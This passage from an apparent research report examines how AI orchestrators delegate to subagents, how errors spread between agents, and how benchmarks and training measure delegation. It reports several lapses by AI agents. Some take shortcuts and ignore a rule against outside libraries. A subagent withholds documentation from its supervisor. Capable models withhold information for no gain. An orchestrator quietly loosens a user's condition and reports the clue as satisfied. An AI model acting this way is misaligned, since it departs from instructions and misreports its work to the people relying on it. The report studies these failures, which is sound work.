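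In one of Lin's examples, the team told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but the agents used outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin calls this an oversight in the instructions, and the instructions for a later run corrected it by listing the forbidden libraries. The rule might also have been lost in a handoff. Workers in the final design have no information about the larger system, so a worker whose task did not repeat the rule would not have been told to avoid libraries. Lin does not print the task descriptions, which would show whether the rule was passed on.

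Lin also found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding, and that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. If the planning result holds, skill at delegating is partly separate from skill at coding, but Lin gives no scores for either comparison.

### Duplicated work without an orchestrator

Agents can also duplicate each other's work when no orchestrator has written a brief. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. "I don't use an orchestration agent," he writes. All the agents worked from a prompt he had written, and each decided for itself what to do next. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared project. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the software that synchronized their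 copies of the project made it choose another.

This worked as long as the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which amounted to a single enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini fixed this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. Because the test chose files at random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

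Duplication is weak evidence of a bad brief, because it can happen whenever agents that cannot see each other's work face a job with no obvious division. A semiconductor question divides easily by period or region, so a better brief could have prevented the overlap in Anthropic's example. In Carlini's project, the agents had no way to divide the kernel until he built a tool to split it.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a session that falls between these cases. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code with four subagents. Two of them had different tasks and different files, but both had to understand the same part of the program before they could start, so each read it separately. Garg concluded that the orchestrator had split the work too finely. He would group tasks by the knowledge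 they require, and he now treats overlapping files as a reason to merge tasks. Clearer wording in either brief would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the plan.

Garg's title refers to another problem. When he asked for a status check that the orchestrator had suggested, the tool that ran the check loaded a running subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context. This happened twice, and the text stayed there for the rest of the session. The orchestrator rated this as more wasteful than the duplicated reading, but Garg warns that it was assessing its own mistake and that he had no token counts to check the assessment against. The extra text might make later briefs worse, although Garg does not report a case where it did.

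In a later session, Garg loaded files of coding guidance, called skills, into the orchestrator and assumed that its subagents would follow them. A subagent does not receive them unless the orchestrator passes them on. He considered requiring his approval before every delegation, but decided that the orchestrator only lacked this fact. He now has it name the relevant skills in each brief and tell the subagent which file to load. Before adding a rule, he asks whether a reasonably competent orchestrator would decide correctly if given the missing fact. If so, he states the fact and leaves the decision to the orchestrator. He calibrated his rules on Claude Sonnet 5 and has not tested them on other models.

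### What the repairs suggest about causes

Most of these writers had a commercial interest in their conclusions. Anthropic sells the tokens that multi-agent systems use in large quantities, and Cognition was selling a single-agent product when it advised against multi-agent systems. Their accounts of failure are more credible than their success figures, because a company gains little by admitting that its product started 50 subagents for a simple question. But the companies chose which failures to publish, often ones they had already fixed, and none of these reports includes an independent replication.

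Carlini's project is easier to check because its code and history are public. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code, and *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed. Lattner was judging the finished compiler, though, so his review doesn't show how well the agents divided the work.

With these reservations, the repairs mostly support skill failure as the explanation. Anthropic and Garg both report that an orchestrator delegated better after they told it what subagents need, and Lin got more ambitious plans by naming a number. The models seem to have been capable of better briefs and plans but didn't write them unprompted. Yan's view that they lacked practice also supports this explanation. The problem may be shrinking, since Yan found by April 2026 that models had become much better at condensing their context for others,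 but Kolev's and Garg's cases are more recent.

There is also evidence for context-boundary loss. Cognition improved one handoff by copying the whole context. Anthropic recommends that subagents save large results to files and send the orchestrator only a reference, to avoid another summary. The two causes are hard to separate because an instruction to write fuller briefs both improves the writing and moves more information across the boundary. Checking whether the orchestrator had the missing information helps. In the semiconductor case, it knew how it had divided the work, so the omission looks like a lack of skill. Yan's managers had not read enough of the codebase, so better writing could not have supplied the missing details.

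No builder here reports fixing a problem by correcting an orchestrator's priorities, but none describes a test for them either. Builders mostly investigate visible problems such as duplicated searches, high costs and broken code, and a brief that steered subagents towards one kind of answer might cause none of these. Anthropic did find that its early agents consistently chose pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. It took human testers reading the results to notice this, and adding instructions about source quality helped to resolve it. The fact that instructions helped suggests a bad search habit more than a competing aim.

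## How errors spread between agents in traces and team comparisons

A trace is a log of every message, tool call and result in a run, in order. Researchers can use traces to follow an error from the brief where it began to the final answer. Builders' accounts of their own products seldom allow this.

### The route of one wrong statement

Suppose the orchestrator in the Lisbon case misreads the price limit and writes "under 120 euros for the whole stay". The subagent cannot see the conversation, so it searches for rooms at 40 euros a night, finds none, and replies that the historic centre has no accessible hotels within the budget. The orchestrator now has a false statement in its context that looks like a research result. In its next brief, it may write that the centre has no suitable hotels and send another subagent to search the suburbs. That brief doesn't mention the price, so nobody could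 find the original mistake by reading it.

Several things could have stopped the error. The harness could have attached the user's message to the first brief, or the subagent could have asked whether 40 euros a night was the limit. If the subagent had stated in its reply the limit it applied, the orchestrator could have compared that limit with the user's request. Before writing the next brief, the orchestrator could have checked the claim about the centre or marked it as unconfirmed. A final check could also have helped, but only if it compared the answer with the user's request rather than with the faulty brief, which the answer matched.

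*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts checks in similar places: the task and role specifications, the handoffs, and the completion criteria. It also argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still cause an accident together.

A subagent can find information that corrects its instructions and fail to pass it back. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace in which a supervisor agent told a subagent to log in to a phone app with the user's email address. The subagent opened the app's documentation, which listed the phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway, received an error, and asked the supervisor for the correct username and password without mentioning the documentation. The logins kept failing, and so did the task. The supervisor had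 access to the user's contact details, so telling it that the username was the phone number would probably have solved the problem.

Cemri and colleagues label this case as information withholding. They fault the subagent for its reply and the supervisor for not asking, but the first wrong statement was in the supervisor's instruction.

Errors can also spread through misplaced confidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

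### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues built the best-known classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts derived the categories from 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks. Three annotators then independently labeled 15 of the traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from a small number of traces and from annotators who had just settled their disagreements together.

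OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, after reaching a kappa of 0.77 with the human experts. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b. Newer models have long surpassed all of these, so the rates below are historical. Each rate is a share of all the failures found, not the chance that a run contains that failure.

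| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
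| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Most of the 44.2 percent consists of repeated steps and missed stopping points, so it is not the share of failures due to bad specifications. The two modes that mention specifications make up 13.3 percent, and they cover agents that disobeyed a specification, which can happen even with an excellent brief. Adding failures to ask for clarification, lost history and withheld information brings the total to about 24 percent, a generous upper estimate for failures that might involve delegation. MAST has no separate label for a vague brief, and a condition missing from a brief could count as withheld information.

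The choice of systems also limits how far these rates apply to orchestrators. Of the 1,642 traces, 1,357 came from the frameworks MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with roles and phases that their developers set in advance, and AG2 is a toolkit for building conversations between agents. Most of the traces therefore probably contain few task instructions that an orchestrator wrote itself.

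Cemri and colleagues raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percent by giving its agents better role specifications, with the same user prompt and the same model, GPT-4o. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6 percent. They conclude that many failures come from the design of the system and that better models alone will not remove them. These results support the claim about design, but the claim about better models is a conjecture, since those models did not yet exist.

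They also argue that better message formats would not be enough, because agents that shared a framework and wrote in ordinary language still failed to work out what the others needed to know. In this report's terms, that is a skill failure that causes a context-boundary loss, similar to what happened when the managers at Cognition mistook their own state for shared state.

### Later uses of the taxonomy

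Newer work keeps MAST's broad categories but raises doubts about some of its labels. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones, so repeating steps, the most common failure in MAST's original data, may often be a normal part of exploring a problem. GPT-OSS-120B had higher rates in nearly every category when it failed, which suggests that the failure profile depends heavily on the model.

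One response is to give each system its own set of error labels. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives each set from the system's traces and accepts it only if independent annotators can apply it consistently. On TRAIL, a benchmark of agent errors, these labels matched expert judgments better than the benchmark's handmade labels did.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a larger sample of 3,211 failed runs and sorts failures into 26 detailed labels, grouped into 11 narrower and 6 broad categories. Fifty runs were enough to find every category, but finding 99.2 percent of the detailed labels took 2,000. Poor information sharing was among the rarest labels, as information withholding was in MAST. It may actually be rare, but it is also hard to detect, because an annotator can notice that an agent left something out only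 if the missing fact appears elsewhere in the trace and is clearly important.

### Error amplification with and without an orchestrator

Failure counts from existing systems do not show whether an orchestrator makes errors more or less likely to spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five agent system designs with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, but the figures below are from the preprint.

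In the independent design, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator splits the task and checks the results over several rounds. In the decentralized design, agents debate each other directly. The hybrid design is centralized but also lets subagents send some messages directly to each other. Kim and colleagues ran these designs on six benchmarks covering web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. They used nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

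| Design | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent:

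A = E(team) / E(single)

The paper puts the ratio of team to single-agent failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor, which is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The average success rates in the table imply failure ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.

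A simple model shows how checking can reduce amplification. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), n agents work on separate subtasks, each goes wrong with probability p, and the whole task fails if one error survives. Without checks, the task-level factor is

A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

which is never more than n. With five agents and a 10 percent error rate, the team fails 4.1 times as often as one agent does on one subtask. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the factor falls to 1.2. Both numbers assume that errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for a chain of handoffs.

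Kim and colleagues' other measurements are consistent with this. Designs in which agents check each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 percent on average, while the independent design increased them by 4.6 percent. Failures to use previously established information stood at 15.8 to 25.2 percent in single agents and 8.3 percent in centralized teams. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments accounted for 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones. However, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success once the regression included the other measures of coordination, so these results are weak evidence that error spread explains why some teams do better than others.

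An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false statement like an infection. If β is the rate at which it passes between connected agents, δ the rate at which agents drop it, and A the matrix of connections between them, then it spreads at first when

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. For an orchestrator with n subagents that do not talk to each other, ρ(A) is √n. With four subagents, agents have to drop the error at least twice as fast as it passes along a connection, and with nine, three times as fast. In the experiments, errors reached the whole team quickly when messages went through a hub and more slowly in decentralized teams.

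This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose centralized teams had the lowest amplification of the four. The results may differ because the errors start in different places. An orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake when it checks the reply, but a mistake in the orchestrator's own context can enter every brief it writes, and there may be nobody checking those briefs.

### When teams beat one agent

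On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One subagent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft planning, the same design lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. For crafting tasks, orchestrators had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Rewording the briefs would not have fixed this division, because only the last step needed an agent.

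Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but its regression term is only suggestive after a correction for testing many predictors, and they treat it as a directional pattern because the data come from just six benchmarks. The term that passes their strictest test shows instead that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The threshold also has exceptions. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already solved 62.9 percent, while centralized teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents solved only 34.4 percent.

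In software repair, all four team designs did somewhat worse than a single agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together perform worse than one alone.

A smaller experiment on web research mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, centralized teams did better with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator than with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator. This suggests that a weak orchestrator's briefs were not the main obstacle, but does not establish it, because the experiment used only one benchmark and measured final answers without examining the briefs.

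### Equal thinking budgets

Teams often use far more computation than single agents, as Anthropic found with its research system, so when a team does better, the extra computation may be the reason. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers.

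Their theoretical argument starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. But this holds only for an ideal reader, and a real model may miss a fact in a long text that it would notice in a short summary. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. A subagent that searches the web can bring back facts the orchestrator never had, so the argument does not rule out gains from delegated research.

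Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require combining several facts. With at most 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8 percent correct, compared with 33.3 to 38.8 percent for the five team designs. Teams were ahead on average only at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

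At 10,000 tokens, the difference between single agents and teams depended on how the team divided the work. Single agents averaged 42.6 percent. Three designs that gave every agent the full question (a debate, specialist roles, and several independent attempts with a judge) scored 42.0 to 42.3 percent. The two designs in which a planner split the question into subtasks scored 38.7 and 39.9 percent. The averages have no confidence intervals, and many of the individual results overlap, but they suggest that dividing the question lowered scores more than using several agents did.

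Tran and Kiela also examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent was right and the planner's sequential team was wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote down the correct answer while working but lost it before the final reply. In most of the others, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning. Tran and Kiela attribute this to drift, in which the team considered more possibilities while the single agent stayed closer to the conditions in the question.

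The single model's advantage reversed when the input was damaged badly enough. The sequential team did better when 70 percent of the words given to Qwen3 were masked or replaced with random ones. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce a clear reversal. These results give some support to the usual reason for delegating, that a single model handles a cluttered context poorly, though random words are a harsher test than a long conversation.

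A gain credited to delegation is therefore hard to interpret unless a single agent was tested on the same budget. But extra computation cannot explain every gain. Kim and colleagues also matched budgets and still found a large advantage for delegation in financial analysis. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so their results are weak evidence about tasks where subagents mainly read different sources in parallel.

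### Locating a failure and explaining it

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game "without having a fixed word bank", but the program it wrote used a fixed list. MAST's label for such a case is disobeying the task specification. That label fits all four explanations for the failure, from being unable to write the alternative to preferring whatever finished the program soonest.

The trace can help narrow down the cause. If the condition is missing from the programmer's instructions, the fault lies in an earlier message. If it is there, it probably wasn't lost in passing between the agents' contexts. But even a full trace records only what the agents wrote, and different causes can produce the same text. Any reasoning included in the log may offer a clue but could be incomplete.

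The diagnosis of a failed run can depend on which judge makes it. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final answers and correct answers, and their explanations for the failures differed. The judges had only the outcomes, and they might have agreed more with full traces.

Changing a run and replaying it provides better evidence of what caused a failure than reading the trace. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a tool whose training data came from replaying runs with one step altered and from deliberately inserting faults. If restoring a missing condition to a brief turns a failure into a success, the omission mattered, though the replay would not show why the orchestrator left it out.

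*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested whether language models fail to cooperate because they can't or because they don't, even when they could. It told groups of models to maximize the group's revenue, and helping cost an agent nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The experiment separated the two kinds of failure by automating one side of the communication at a time, and it found that several capable models withheld information with nothing to gain. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and small incentives to share helped those that had withheld information. The agents were peers, so the result does not show that orchestrators withhold information from subagents, but it suggests that a capable model may omit information for reasons other than lack of skill.

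## Benchmarks and training of orchestrators

If orchestrators write bad briefs because they lack skill, more capable models and models trained to delegate should delegate better. Two benchmarks and a training project from 2026 provide evidence on both predictions, though they measure the results of delegation more than the content of the briefs.

### Ten orchestrators with the same subagents

SwarmBench, which Gao and colleagues released in August 2026, has 8 tasks with 50 problems each. In one, subagents have to download about 11 files from a simulated website full of drafts and duplicates. In another, the orchestrator stays at a base on a hidden map and sends out scouts to find keys and open treasure chests, and slower carriers to bring the chests back. The other six cover hard mathematics, long documents, software failures, reviews of scientific papers, survey articles and tables of facts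 from the web.

The orchestrator could not use tools or answer a problem itself, and part of the task's context was hidden from it. Ten models took this role in turn. Each chose its subagents from the same pool of six models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a short description of each to go by. These are the scores of five of the ten, out of 100:

| Orchestrator | All eight tasks | Mathematics | Other seven tasks |
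|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | 82.97 | 45.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | 60.00 | 41.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397b-a17b | 40.62 | 64.00 | 37.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.05 | 44.00 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b | 25.15 | 69.00 | 18.89 |

The subagents came from the same pool, so the large differences in score must come from the orchestrators. GPT-5.4 scored best on six of the eight tasks. Qwen3-30b-a3b, with six models available, scored barely higher than GPT-5-mini did alone (24.41).

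The results for the two Qwen models mostly fit the skill explanation. The model with 397 billion parameters beat the one with 30 billion on seven tasks, and the small one often cost more to run. The exception is mathematics, where the small model won by five points. The orchestrator sees more of the problem in mathematics than in any other task, so a model that reasons well may work out much of the solution while writing the brief, in which case the score partly measures mathematical ability. The small model also belongs to an older generation, so the two differ in more than size.

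Gao and colleagues also tested whether teams did better only because they used more computation. They had a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had used as much computation as a team led by the same model. The team still scored higher on three of four tasks, including writing survey articles, where it scored 40.50 and the single agent scored 31.25.

### How a model judged the briefs

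A judge model read the runs and scored each orchestrator separately on splitting the task, creating and instructing subagents, and combining their replies. It was instructed to ignore whether the final answer was correct. Under the rubric for creating and instructing subagents, roles should not overlap and subtasks should be "concrete, bounded, and actionable". This rubric penalizes vague roles such as "help me think" and subtasks too broad for one subagent. The rubric for splitting the task also penalizes invented subproblems that do not belong to the task, which would catch some added assumptions.

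To test the judge, Gao and colleagues had a person score 50 runs of each task. The judge's scores correlated with the person's at 0.79 for splitting, 0.77 for delegating and 0.73 for combining. That is good enough to compare models over many runs, but not to trust the judge's score for a single brief. Because only one person scored the runs, we also don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

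Orchestrators scored lowest on combining subagents' replies, and the weaker ones did especially badly at it. Briefs were therefore probably not the worst problem in these runs. But briefs also affect combining, because replies are harder to combine when the orchestrator never asked for a common format or for sources.

The rubric has no item for the user's conditions. The Lisbon brief without the booking rule is as concrete, bounded and actionable as the complete one, so it might score nearly the same.

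### When delegation is optional

SwarmBench requires orchestrators to delegate, so it cannot show whether they can tell when not to. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) lets the orchestrator choose whether to delegate and gives it all the tools it needs to do the job alone. Its 166 tasks come from eight work settings, such as course administration, online shops, stock markets and academic research.

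For each task, the researchers wrote an ideal plan that specifies when to delegate, which part of the work to delegate, and to which kind of subagent. In one task, a student wants a spreadsheet and a slide presentation about five research papers. The ideal plan uses two subagents to survey the sources, then five to read one paper each, and finally two to write the files. The researchers judged that 89 tasks called for delegation and 77 did not.

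The benchmark counts how often an orchestrator delegates in each group and then compares its delegation with the plan:

precision = m / E

recall = m / G

Here E is the number of parts the orchestrator delegated, G the number in the plan, and m the number that match. If an orchestrator delegates ten parts and six of them appear in a plan of eight, its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 75 percent. Another model decides what matches by labeling each part with the source it reads or the kind of file it produces. The wording of the brief doesn't affect matching, so a subagent assigned to write the spreadsheet counts as a match even if its brief leaves out the columns the student asked for.

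These are the results for six of the eight models, with the change in success measured against the same model working alone:

| Model | Delegated when needed | Delegated when not needed | Precision | Recall | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% | 52.7% | 25.2% | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 84.3% | 59.7% | 46.7% | 48.6% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% | 46.4% | 56.9% | +4.2 |
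| MiniMax M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% | 29.4% | 10.5% | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 31.7% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% | 29.6% | 66.7% | −21.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol covered more of the ideal plans than any other model, but it delegated in nearly every task that didn't call for it. With subagents, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and solved only 9 that it had failed alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to errors that one agent passed to the next. In one case, a subagent looked at the data for a few steps and returned a summary that left out details. The subagents that wrote the files relied on that summary, and the model failed a task that it had solved alone in 21 steps.

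The orchestrator's standing instructions may partly explain why this result seems to contradict the idea that abler models delegate better. Its instructions were to delegate only when that was beneficial, but also to pick the narrowest matching specialist whenever one fit the subtask. When Ding and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, it delegated unnecessarily in 57.1 percent of the tasks with this setup and in 9.0 percent with general-purpose subagents instead of specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol may have followed the instruction about specialists more strictly than was useful.

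The comparison between models is also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ran at the maximum, and the harness came from Kimi's developer. The orchestrator delegated nothing in 305 of the 625 cases where the multi-agent setup did better than the single agent, so different instructions or chance must explain those gains.

A further experiment gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plan along with the task. With the same subagents, its match with the plan, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 27.1 percent without the plan to 92.5 percent with it. Even with the plan, its success rate on the tasks it delegated was slightly below that of a single agent. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13 percent fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much.

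### Lessons from past runs

An orchestrator can also improve without any change to the model. SwarmExp, a method that Gao and colleagues tested on four of their tasks, uses a model to turn records of earlier runs into notes for the orchestrator's context. Some notes describe a whole workflow for a type of task, and others are short tips, for example on avoiding duplicate work. The rest are "model cards", which describe what each available subagent model has done well or badly.

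With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.00 to 16.42 on software failures, from 48.19 to 54.65 on survey articles and from 38.67 to 41.59 on web search. It barely changed on long documents (48.82 to 49.07). Removing the model cards lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.49 points. So the orchestrator had lacked information about its subagents, among other things, much as Garg's orchestrator lacked the information that subagents start without its coding guidance.

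Gao and colleagues also gave the notes from GPT-5.4's runs to four other orchestrators, and scores rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But notes from a different task can lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5's web search score fell from 19.05 to 11.42 when it had the notes for long documents.

All the notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, and the paper does not describe a separate set of test problems. The model that wrote the notes had instructions to leave out names, dates and other details of particular problems, which reduces the risk that it passed on answers. The gains might still be smaller on new problems.

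### Training a model to delegate

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a small open model to delegate web research. Lan and colleagues started with Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to do such research alone. When they gave it a tool for calling subagents and instructions to use the tool, the model never called one.

Their harness tells the orchestrator to write each brief as if for a new colleague who has just joined the investigation. The brief should explain:

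- what to investigate and what to return;
- why this matters to the larger question;
- what is already established and what remains uncertain;
- which leads the orchestrator has tried or ruled out.

It should also separate facts from guesses. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion, and the orchestrator must check anything that would change the direction of the research. Anthropic's developers added similar instructions to their own system by hand.

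On 200 questions from the web-search test BrowseComp, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 percent without subagents. Adding a subagent tool with only a technical description raised the score to 50.0 percent, and the full harness raised it to 57.7 percent. The instructions helped more than the tool alone, but the harness also encourages the model to delegate more often and requires citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fuller briefs to subagents contributed.

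To make training data, Lan and colleagues had models answer research questions under this harness and recorded everything they did. Some runs used one model in both roles, while others paired a strong orchestrator with a weaker subagent so that the orchestrator would have to plan more carefully and check more of what the subagent returned. They kept only runs that had a correct final answer and no faults such as invented sources. They then trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning, briefs and reports from those runs.

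The trained model scored 68.1 percent on the full BrowseComp test, up from 43.4 for the original, and 73.3 percent on the Chinese version, up from 46.7. Training on the same data also worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which had no special training in web research beforehand and reached 66.5 percent on the 200 questions. Since a model of that family and size came last in SwarmBench, its weakness as an orchestrator may be due in large part to a lack of training for the role.

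Delegation accounts for only part of the improvement. With the subagent tool switched off, the trained model scored 52.0 percent on the 200 questions and the original scored 43.5. The subagents had improved too, because the same trained model served as both orchestrator and subagent. The results also provide little evidence of whether briefs got better, because the original model never delegated and so wrote none to compare.

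Training doesn't guarantee good delegation either. Kimi K2.5's developers trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the attempts that earn more reward become more likely. In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, but its average score was only 32.81. The unfamiliar harness may have lowered its score.

### What selecting for success leaves in place

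These results mostly support skill failure as the explanation. More capable orchestrators usually did better on SwarmBench, and both notes and training helped. But a model that learns from successful runs also learns any faults those runs share that did not affect the score.

Suppose that in a share p of all runs, the orchestrator leaves one of the user's conditions out of a brief. Those runs succeed at a rate a, and all others at a rate b. If developers keep only the successful runs, the share with the fault becomes

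p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose 10 percent of an orchestrator's runs have an omission in the instructions, and only successful runs are kept for training. If the omission cuts the success rate from 60 to 30 percent, its share of the kept runs drops to 5.3 percent. If it makes no difference to success, its share stays at 10 percent. If it makes the task easier to finish, raising the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, its share rises to 11.8 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success has a similar effect over many rounds.

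The formula scores a fault the same way whatever caused it. Training would remove an orchestrator's preference for expensive hotels if the score penalized hotels over the price limit, but it would leave a preference for one hotel chain if the chain's hotels met every condition in the score. Improvement through training is therefore good evidence that the model lacked skill, but weak evidence that it has no priorities of its own.

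A small departure from the request can pass such a filter, as one run excerpted by Lan and colleagues shows. The user wants to identify an Australian motorway, and one clue is that the consortium building it had earlier completed the first section of a national rail line. The orchestrator finds that different consortia built the two, with one company in common. It reasons that the question may use "consortium" loosely, and in its next brief it has the subagent check whether that company led both. The subagent cannot see the question, so it cannot notice the change. The final answer is correct, but it lists the clue as satisfied without mentioning that the wording doesn't quite fit. The guess did no harm here, but a filter for correct answers would keep this run as a good example.

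None of these evaluations scores whether a brief preserves what the user asked for. A lost condition can still lower the score if it spoils the result, for example when a file in SwarmBench is in the wrong folder or SearchSwarm's orchestrator names a motorway in the wrong state. Ding and colleagues come closest with a label for delegated work that drifts from the task's specification, but they use it only to explain the outcomes of runs, and it shares a category with errors such as choosing the wrong tool. A direct test would compare each brief with the user's conditions, including some conditions that don't affect the final score.

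## A controlled experiment on delegated web search

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared orchestrators' briefs with the user's question and recorded the details the orchestrators added. It also gave the same questions to single agents with the same search tools to measure how delegation affects the answers.

### Four ways to answer the same question

Each question asked for several facts of one kind, such as the release years of five books. The parts did not depend on each other, which should make them easy to delegate. Every model answered in four set-ups:

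- no tools, where the model relied on memory;
- a single agent, which searched the web and opened pages itself;
- forced delegation, where an orchestrator without web access had to send every part to a subagent that could search;
- optional delegation, where the orchestrator could answer a part from memory if it knew the answer.

The orchestrator and subagents had separate contexts, as usual. The researchers instructed the orchestrator to make each subproblem "self-contained", so an orchestrator that added background to a brief was partly following instructions.

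The four models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Newer versions have since replaced several of them. The orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model, so the results don't cover the common arrangement in which a strong orchestrator directs cheaper subagents.

The questions covered four kinds of fact: release years of books, ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, GDP growth rates, and launch years of products that had won a design award. Half of the conditions used facts from 2014 to 2021. The other half used facts from 2025 and 2026 that became available after the models' knowledge cutoffs, when their training data end. A model might be able to answer questions about the older facts from its training data, but it had to look up the recent ones.

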